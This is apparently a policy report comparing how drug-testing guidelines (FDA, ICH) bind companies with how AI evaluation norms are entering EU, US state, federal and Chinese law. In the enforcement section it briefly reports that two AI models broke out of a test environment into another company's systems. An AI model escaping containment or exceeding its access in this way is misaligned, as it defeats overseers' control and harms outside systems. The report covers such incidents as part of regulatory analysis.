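The FDA's rule on its own guidance, *Good guidance practices* (2019) in the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from September 2000. Because of this rule, the stability guideline and E6 carry a notice in the United States that they are not binding on anyone. The FDA may not write "shall", "must" or "required" in guidance except to describe a duty that already exists in law. A company that thinks an official has treated guidance as binding can complain to the official's supervisor, and then up the hierarchy to an ombudsman.

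The same rule gives guidance much of its practical force. Guidance represents the agency's current thinking, so FDA staff may depart from it only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence". A reviewer can accept a study that follows the guideline without anyone's agreement, but needs a justification and a supervisor's agreement to accept one that doesn't. Lietzan (2020), in *Comment from Public Member Erika Lietzan*, describes staff as "somewhat bound" by the rule. FDA lawyers use its wording to force a review of decisions that depart from guidance, and in Lietzan's experience staff take it seriously.

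The company's side of the matter is a calculation. Suppose that departing from a guideline would save a company an amount S, that the departure has a probability p of leading to a refusal or a demand for more data, and that the resulting delay would cost L. The departure pays only if

S > p × L

The FDA's figures put the cost of about 450 heart-rhythm studies at more than $1 billion, an average of at least $2.2 million each. If a delay would cost the company $50 million in lost sales (an invented but plausible figure), running the study is cheaper once skipping it carries more than a 4.4 per cent risk of that delay. The company can lower this risk by asking the FDA about its alternative in advance, which the rule invites it to do. Even so, a fairly small doubt about the reviewers' reaction is enough to make a voluntary test standard practice.

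The FDA has little room to change an ICH guideline. Its internal manual, *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), explains that the agency's offices may make only minor editorial changes, because the FDA has already approved the contents as a member of the ICH Assembly. Larger changes would need new approval from all the ICH parties. Other guidance can still undergo significant policy changes while the offices review it. American companies that dislike a test in an ICH guideline therefore have to object during the public consultation on the draft. After that, they can only argue for an exception for their own drug.

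Dagron quotes a European Medicines Agency procedure, first adopted in 2005, that calls scientific guidelines "soft law" with a "quasi-binding character" where they specify how to fulfil a legal obligation. Applicants must justify any departure from a guideline. National courts have also used ICH guidelines as evidence of the state of the art in drug research, as a German administrative court did in 2009. Dagron concludes that applicants have no choice in practice but to follow the guidelines. This is somewhat overstated, since a good justification for departing from one can succeed.

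### When a court treats guidance as binding

American courts have a test for identifying guidance that is officially voluntary but binding in practice. Its best-known statement is in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the cases against agencies.

The dispute concerned operating permits for sources of air pollution. A 1990 law required factories and power stations to hold these permits, which state authorities issue. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objects to a permit within 45 days, the state cannot issue it. An EPA rule of 1992 required permits to include periodic monitoring where the underlying emission standard had no periodic testing. In 1998, two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that interpreted the rule more broadly, so that states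 also had to judge whether existing tests were sufficient. Power companies and trade associations from the chemical and petroleum industries sued. The EPA replied that the document was not binding and therefore not final, so the court could not review it.

The court held that a document is "for all practical purposes 'binding'" when the agency behaves as if it were, and gave four signs of this:

- The agency acts as if a document from headquarters controls decisions in the field.
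- It treats the document in the same way as a regulation that went through the full legal procedure.
- It bases enforcement actions on the document.
- It leads companies or state authorities to believe that it will declare permits invalid unless they comply.

The EPA had conceded that its position on the main issue was settled, and its field officials had to apply it. The judges objected that an agency could make law without public participation by issuing ever more detailed explanations of vague regulations. They set the guidance aside because it had impermissibly broadened the 1992 rule, according to the summary in ELR's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000).

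An ICH guideline shows some of these signs, since FDA staff need a supervisor's agreement to depart from it. But the FDA's rule expressly allows alternatives, the agency consults the public on drafts, and a guideline like the one on stability testing explains a requirement for adequate data without extending it to new subjects. Later case law also favours the agency. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court gave most weight to a document's legal effect and declined to review EPA guidance on mining permits, although applicants had good reason to follow it.

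Drug companies have little to gain from such a case anyway. If a court set aside the stability guideline, the regulation requiring stability data would remain, and the same reviewers would still decide which data were adequate. The company would also have sued an agency whose approval it needs for its next product. The guideline would lose more of its force if reviewers accepted alternatives so readily that p fell close to zero, or if a legislature let companies sell drugs without approval, because companies could then ignore the guideline at little risk.

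### Section 745A(a) and the electronic dossier

Congress has made one exception to the principle that guidance does not bind. It concerns the format of the dossier that a company submits.

ICH's Common Technical Document, guideline M4, sets the order of a dossier's contents. Module 1 holds regional forms and information, Module 2 summaries, Module 3 the data on quality, Module 4 the reports on laboratory and animal studies, and Module 5 the reports on trials in people. The electronic version, the eCTD, also specifies how to name, link and replace the files, so that a reviewer's software can display the current state of a dossier after years of amendments. The EU made the M4 structure compulsory through a directive, and the United States did so through a guidance document.

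Section 745A(a) of the American drug law, which Congress added on 9 July 2012, requires companies to submit their applications in an electronic format that the FDA specifies in final guidance, beginning no earlier than 24 months after the guidance is issued. The FDA must first give public notice and an opportunity to comment. The section does not mention ICH or the eCTD. The FDA explained its reading of the section in *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014), which omits the usual notice that guidance is only a recommendation because it "contains only binding provisions". The FDA then chose the ICH format in a second guidance document on 5 May 2015, which started the 24-month period. The dates below come from the current revision, the FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2024).

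| Type of submission | Date on which the eCTD became compulsory |
|---|---|
| Applications to sell new, generic and most biological drugs | 5 May 2017 |
| Applications to start commercial trials | 5 May 2018 |
| Most master files, in which suppliers give the FDA confidential details of their products | 5 May 2018, postponed from 5 May 2017 |
| Master files on packaging materials | Never. The FDA postponed the date to 2018, 2019 and then 2020, and exempted these files in February 2020 |

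The FDA will not file or receive a submission that is not in the required format, so the review does not begin. Non-commercial trials and requests to give an unapproved drug to seriously ill patients are exempt. The FDA can also grant waivers, for instance to some makers of the short-lived radioactive drugs used in medical scans.

The FDA interprets the 24-month minimum as applying only to new formats, so it may require an updated version of an existing format after 12 or 18 months, and small corrections almost at once. When ICH revises the eCTD, the FDA can therefore make the new version compulsory without another act of Congress or another two-year wait. The agency still decides whether to do so, unlike the British authorities under their open reference to E6.

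The section covers only the format of submissions. It requires companies to put stability data in the right place in Module 3, but not to store the samples at 25°C. It probably still reinforces the other guidelines, because a missing study is easy to see in a dossier with a fixed place for each kind of ICH study. If the FDA tried to use the section to prescribe the tests themselves, it would exceed the authority the section gives it, and a court would probably stop it. Guidance issued without public comment would also fail to meet the statute's conditions.

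Binding guidance can fail in a more ordinary way, as it did with the packaging files. The suppliers mostly make bottles, stoppers and films, and many also sell to other industries. After several rounds of complaints from industry, the FDA dropped the requirement three months before the last deadline. It could do so because Congress had let it write exemptions.

### The price of membership

Drug regulators bind themselves to ICH guidelines when they join. Besides the three guidelines required for entry, Lindström-Gommers (2016), in *ICH Reform*, lists two other conditions. A regulator must have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years and appointed experts to working groups. ICH divides its guidelines into three tiers, each with its own deadline:

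- *Tier 1, before joining*: the three entry guidelines, Q1, Q7 and E6.
- *Tier 2, within five years of joining*: E2A on the rapid reporting of serious side effects in trials, E2B on the electronic format of those reports, E2D on reporting after approval, M1 on a common dictionary of medical terms (MedDRA), and M4 on the Common Technical Document.
- *Tier 3, as soon as possible*: all the remaining guidelines.

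The order makes sense because the Tier 2 guidelines mostly concern the exchange of information, which is of limited use to other members until everyone reports side effects in the same terms. Observers have no duty to implement the guidelines.

ICH checks progress in implementing its guidelines through surveys of regulators and companies, run by CIRS, an independent research centre. The surveys distinguish three stages. A regulator first declares that it has implemented a guideline. The implementation is adequate if the regulator has not modified the text, or has modified it for good reasons and without increasing the regulatory burden. The regulator adheres to the guideline if it consistently applies it in practice.

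Among the newer members, implementation of the Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47 per cent in 2019 to 64 per cent in 2021 and 73 per cent in 2024, as Eglovitch (2024) reports in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*. For the Tier 3 guidelines in the survey, it rose from 70 per cent in 2021 to 79 per cent in 2024. The Tier 2 increase may partly reflect who joined, since Britain's regulator became a member in 2022 and had applied ICH guidelines for decades as part of the EU. The Tier 1 condition seems to work even before a country joins. Nigeria and South Africa had both implemented Q1 and E6 by the 2024 survey, when they were still observers.

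Egypt is an example of how ICH membership affects companies. Its regulator, the Egyptian Drug Authority, was one of the ten newer members in the 2024 survey. The authority's *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026), a notice sent to companies in March 2026, adopts all of ICH's quality guidelines. Applicants are to read the notice together with the authority's own inspection guidance. A manufacturer that sells only in Egypt now has to plan for standards that ICH wrote mainly for companies selling new drugs in the richest markets.

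According to *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China*, China usually required clinical data from Chinese patients before its reforms and accepted little foreign evidence, so new drugs arrived late. Its regulator joined ICH in 2017 and announced early in 2018 when it would apply all five Tier 2 guidelines. *Harmonizing health* measures submission lag, the delay between a company's application in the United States or the EU and its application elsewhere. Of the countries in its sample, China had the largest fall in this lag after joining. *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* credits the ICH guidelines with bringing Chinese approvals of innovative drugs almost level with American ones.

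That probably gives ICH too much credit. *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* recounts that the Chinese government had begun a wider reform of drug review in August 2015. The regulator also sped up its reviews and began to accept data from international trials. *Harmonizing health* warns that the governments that join ICH may simply be those that have decided to strengthen their regulators. Membership and a shorter lag would then have a common cause. The guidelines probably still helped, because a company can hardly submit one dossier in two countries at the same time if their requirements differ.

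ICH's main sanction against newer members that fall behind is to bar them from standing for election to its Management Committee, and the surveys help to determine who is eligible. The founding regulators have permanent seats and do not face that test. RAPS reports that the practical reasons for gaps in the 2021 survey included agencies' lack of capacity, conflicts with local requirements and poor understanding of the guideline. A government could also join for the prestige and implement the guidelines only on paper. The companies' answers are a check on this, and in 2024 they mostly matched what the regulators declared. But 70 per cent of the companies that CIRS approached responded, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH: Report of 2024 Implementation Survey*, and companies have more reason to complain about a regulator that asks for too much than about one that asks for too little.

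Under the definition of adequacy, a regulator that adds a safety test to an ICH guideline may be judged to have implemented it inadequately, because the test increases the burden on companies. Membership thus discourages countries from requiring more than the guideline does, as well as less.

### Countries with no seat

ICH guidelines also spread to countries that had not promised to follow them. Singapore became an observer in 2007 and a member only in November 2017, but its regulator, HSA, lists several guidelines as in use before 2008. Two mechanisms account for most of this spread.

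A guideline can bind companies through exports. A factory in a country outside ICH that makes an active ingredient for American or European medicines has to satisfy American or European buyers and inspectors, which in practice means following Q7. Running a second, looser system for the home market also costs money, so the factory may apply Q7 to everything it makes. In 1999 ICH set up a Global Cooperation Group to spread its guidelines, and in 2007 it invited eight non-member countries to take part, including India, China and Brazil. According to Dagron, the criteria included whether a country supplied the ICH regions with active ingredients, medicines or clinical data.

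The other mechanism is reliance on foreign approvals. A regulator with a small staff cannot reassess every trial, so it may ask for a certificate that the exporting country has approved the medicine and concentrate on local questions. Because the foreign approval rests on ICH tests, the importing country accepts the ICH standard along with the decision. The WHO strengthened this link when it tied its label "stringent regulatory authority", for regulators whose approvals others could trust, to ICH membership. As ICH admitted more countries, the label became harder to defend, and the WHO began changing the definition, as reported in Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*.

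WHO had earlier raised concerns about the effects of ICH guidelines outside ICH, in the report of a 2001 meeting that Dagron describes. The report found the guidelines' scientific level very high but warned that Q7 "creates increased rigidity in the starting material supply system", with consequences for prices and availability. It also doubted that tighter specifications for starting materials always made medicines safer. Smaller manufacturers in developing countries and makers of generics, the cheap copies of drugs whose patents have expired, might be unable to meet these specifications. If these companies left the market, patients could lose a cheap medicine that was good enough, with nothing to replace it.

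*The globalisation of regulatory requirements*, an expert paper for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objected to the standards on political grounds, because developing countries had no part in writing them. It described ICH as a "creeping privatization" of international regulation, driven by companies that wanted to sell new drugs sooner and in more places.

ICH and its supporters have answered the criticism by defending shared standards and by opening the organisation to more members. Contributors to its anniversary publication, mostly officials and industry representatives who had worked with ICH, argue that shared standards lower prices because manufacturers, including generic ones, no longer produce separate data for each market. One adds that a regulator or factory that aims at an ICH guideline and falls short still improves. Others want poorer countries to aim, with training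 and support, for full implementation of the key guidelines rather than minimum standards. The 2015 reform let more regulators join, and the international association of generic manufacturers became a member, so companies that participants at the WHO meeting had worried about now have experts in the working groups. The Global Cooperation Group, sometimes presented as another response, was founded two years before the meeting.

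The argument about prices holds for a manufacturer that exports, since it pays once for compliance and gains several markets. It is much weaker for one that makes a basic antibiotic for local clinics, which pays the same costs and gains no new customers. A seat in a working group does not cover the cost of new equipment either. The WHO's concern was therefore reasonable for such manufacturers, and Egypt's notice suggests it has become more relevant as membership has grown.

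Spillover stops where a country has neither exporters to protect nor a need for foreign approvals, or where enough countries agree on a different standard. In 2003, for example, ICH adopted a guideline, Q1F, that set the long-term storage conditions for stability tests in countries with hot climates at 30°C and 65 per cent relative humidity. The countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, none of which was then a member of ICH, considered this too dry for their climate and settled on 75 per cent in 2005. ICH withdrew Q1F the following year and left the regions and WHO to set the conditions. Companies that wanted to sell in the Southeast Asian countries had to test at the higher humidity.

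## How AI evaluation norms are entering law

Drug testing guidelines can bind companies without legislation because reviewers who can refuse to approve a drug expect companies to run the recommended tests. Most developers of frontier AI models face no such review, so the norms for testing their models started as promises to governments. Since 2023, lawmakers in the EU, China and several American states have attached legal consequences to some of these norms.

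### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Company staff and outsiders would both test for risks including biological and chemical weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour. Other commitments covered sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

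*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text of the eight commitments. A company got the point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

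The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the risks listed in the commitments. They were also the only companies that had shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with CAISI's predecessor. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to advertise them.

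Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies scored more than two of the three points, so the average could be at most 20.8 per cent.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company might guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. Companies that make no AI-generated images or sound automatically got full marks for labelling them. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but the first group may already have had better practices, so the gap doesn't show that signing changed anyone's behaviour.

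The more useful result for lawmakers is that the two researchers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, even though they were reading the same text and had access to the same documents. Wang and colleagues partly blame the wording, which asks companies, for example, to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps after six months.

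In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, AI companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. About a dozen companies had done so by the end of 2025. A framework is easier to check than a general promise, but the company can rewrite it, and the Seoul text provides no remedy if the company ignores it.

### The evaluation duty in the EU AI Act

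The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains the first broad legal duty to evaluate frontier models. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, the legal term for red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

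Article 55 resembles the American requirement of "adequate and well-controlled" drug trials. It is fully binding and leaves open which tests are good enough. When the Act became law in 2024, standardised protocols for such tests hardly existed, so the legislators referred to documents that others still had to write. A provider can show that it complies in one of three ways:

- *By meeting a harmonised standard.* This is a European technical standard, written at the Commission's request, that gives whoever follows it a presumption of conformity. The regulator then has to assume that the provider complies with whatever duties the standard covers, unless it can show otherwise.
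- *By following the EU Code of Practice.* Providers may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists.
- *By its own means.* The provider then has to convince the Commission that its alternative is adequate.

The third route keeps the Code and the standards formally voluntary. The FDA likewise keeps ICH guidelines formally voluntary by stating that a company may use "an alternative approach."

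### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluators

Thirteen independent experts, whom the Commission's AI Office appointed as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive drafts. An ICH guideline starts as a text that regulators and company experts sign together, but companies did not sign off on the Code's drafts. Each company could only sign or refuse the finished Code.

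The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Three weeks later, the Commission and the member states judged it adequate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. No large Chinese developer was on the first list.

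The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains most of what the Code has on testing. A signatory has to examine four risks in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For its evaluations, the Code sets these conditions:

- The tests must have internal and external validity and be reproducible.
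- Evaluators must try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, at least as hard as the people likely to misuse it.
- Evaluators need suitable expertise, access to the model, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.
- Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the provider has searched and found nobody suitable.
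- The provider reports the results to the AI Office before it puts the model on the market.

The requirement to match likely misusers addresses one of the main weaknesses of AI tests, which is that poor prompting can produce low scores. But the Code describes a good evaluation without specifying which tests to use. Two signatories can assess the same risk with different questions and pass marks, and each sets its own level of acceptable risk. The Code is more precise than the Seoul commitments and less precise than the ICH stability guideline, but it is closer to the Seoul commitments.

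Legal interpretation of the Code has already begun. In October 2026 the EU published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the provision's purpose. It also applies general principles of EU law, including *effet utile*, the rule that a provision should be read so that it has practical effect. It ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

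The study's close reading of the text suggests that at least some officials and lawyers expect disputes over the exact words. But the study does not bind the Commission or the courts, and it covers company organisation rather than tests. ICH publishes questions and answers on the meaning of its guidelines, which serve much the same purpose and carry more authority because the regulators who will apply the guidelines have agreed on them.

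### Harmonised standards and their delays

The EU has used harmonised standards for product safety since the 1980s. The law states the essential requirements, for example that a toy must not poison a child. The Commission then asks private European bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail, and publishes a reference to the finished standard in the Official Journal. From then on, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may use another method, but must then prove that its product meets the requirements.

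In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards under the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The request covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, but not the evaluation of general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was meant to fill that gap temporarily, and no replacement is expected soon.

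The missing standards contributed to a change in the law. In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the high-risk rules so that the standards and other support would have time to be ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

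The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed, which is a little surprising because neither they nor the duties for high-risk systems had harmonised standards. The Code of Practice probably made the difference, because it gave providers of general-purpose models a document to follow, and providers of high-risk systems had none. Drug regulation avoided this problem because the FDA decided case by case what counted as an adequate study until the ICH guidelines arrived.

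### When a private standard becomes part of EU law

Two rulings by the Court of Justice explain what would happen to a standard on AI evaluation once the Commission had published its reference.

The first case, James Elliott Construction, arose after floors in a Dublin building cracked because the crushed stone beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that swells. The builder sued the supplier. A private body had written the harmonised standard for such stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, overseen the work and published the reference, and compliance gave a presumption of conformity. The court held that the standard had legal effects even though the supplier could have proved the quality of its stone in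 another way.

In the 2024 case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright, which earns them money. The court annulled the refusal, holding that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read the standards because they are part of EU law.

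The EU's highest court could interpret a harmonised standard for testing frontier models, and anyone could ask to read the standard. The text would therefore have to leave out the test questions to keep them from leaking.

It is unsettled whether the Code of Practice is also part of EU law. The argument that it is rests on three facts: the AI Act provides for the Code, the AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission judged the result adequate. The argument that it isn't is that following the Code gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission did not request it from a standards body. The Act lets the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, which would make the argument for legal effect much stronger.

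### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the work. The Office has also hired an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, to advise on matters that include model testing, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report breaches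 of Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of models with systemic risk, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers got additional questions about Article 55. As he reads the requests, the Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That is more than the Act requires, since a company that has not signed the Code must meet the Act's duties but may do so by means that look nothing like the Code. If the Office does measure non-signatories against the chapters, the Code is moving from the first degree of bindingness to the second, as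 the stability guideline did in the United States. Meta, which did not sign the Code, would be the test case. But this is one practitioner's interpretation of letters that the Office has not published.

AI incidents over the summer soon tested the new powers. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In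 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asks the Commission to follow its requests with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the means to check claims about computing power and test results. The second point is stronger. A drug regulator can check a company's claims against laboratory and hospital files. The AI Office began with a new enforcement team of 38 (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), and by October critics in Europe were complaining about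 the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

Four months is too short to judge the Office. The FDA needed more than a decade to work through the old drugs that Congress told it in 1962 to review. So far, though, the force of the Code depends on what companies think the Office might do.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses, and how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus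 best practices". Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement.

The phrase about standards is a weak reference clause because it names no document and requires only a description. A developer could mention NIST's draft on automated evaluations, the International Network's guidance or the Frontier Model Forum's reports, and explain in a paragraph how it uses them, or even that it uses hardly any. EU law on clinical trials, by contrast, requires sponsors to take appropriate account of ICH's guidelines, and an inspector can ask whether they did.

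A stronger provision of SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California can now enforce frameworks that companies could ignore without legal risk under the Seoul commitments. Companies can still amend their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. One drawback is that cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise less, because a developer can be penalized for falling short of an ambitious framework but not for meeting a modest one.

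*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53's approach as a response to a dilemma over evidence. Acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check, so that later laws can rest on better information. The report argues that the law's effect depends on choices California is making now: which companies it covers, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials sort the incident reports they receive. It also concedes that the state will have to go beyond SB 53 and needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports, so the report is well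 informed but not detached.

Verification is still limited. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluation but does not require them to use it, and California has no body that reruns the tests.

New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. From January 2027, it will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Ziosi counts Illinois as a third state with a similar framework. Because the laws are similar and apply to the same few companies, each company can use one framework to comply with all three. Drug regulators needed ICH to align their requirements in this way.

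Congress could still overrule the states. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have created a federal framework and temporarily suspended certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmark

The federal government has taken a different approach, aimed at hacking ability alone. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review, which works as follows:

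1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides this on the basis of a classified benchmark of hacking ability, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
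4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, but the White House shortened it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

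As worded, the review has the lowest degree of bindingness. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, goes further and calls the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", in which the president sets the standards and controls the timing of releases without authority from Congress. The claim is plausible, since a company that sells to the government and fears its displeasure has strong reasons to take part. Confirming it would require finding a developer that declined the review and suffered for it. That is hard for outsiders because the White House decided not to publish the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September a coalition asked the president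 to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outside party to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards and the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Their assessments would add some time to the process.

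The FDA also combines the two roles, but its drafts and guidelines are public, and companies can contest how it applies them. The NSA has reasons for secrecy that the FDA lacks, because publishing a hacking benchmark would help attackers and let developers train for the test. Secrecy makes outside assessors more necessary, because if companies and the public cannot check the benchmark for mistakes, someone else with a security clearance has to.

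### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and behaviour in training and in use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
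- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees to it that the company acts on them.

Large companies already organise their financial controls in much this way. Commitment 8 of the EU Code is similar, dividing responsibility for risk among those who own it, those who monitor it, those who provide assurance and those who oversee the whole. Companies that signed both can probably use one structure.

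The Accord is firmer than SB 53 on outside assessment, which it includes as a separate layer, but it contains no test, threshold or deadline and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

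In the Accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could eventually produce the common text on dangerous abilities that governments have not written. The companies also acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to codify the Accord's measures in laws or regulations. Such statements leave room for legislation but do little to advance it. The 2023 commitments included a similar statement, and three years later federal law still has no equivalent of those commitments.

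### China's test questions and pass marks

China has the AI testing norm that most resembles a drug guideline in form. Since August 2023, its interim rules on generative AI have required a security assessment and a filing from any service for the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The rules did not explain how to do the assessment, so TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published a document in February 2024 that does. Providers follow this document, TC260-003, when they register a service with the internet regulator.

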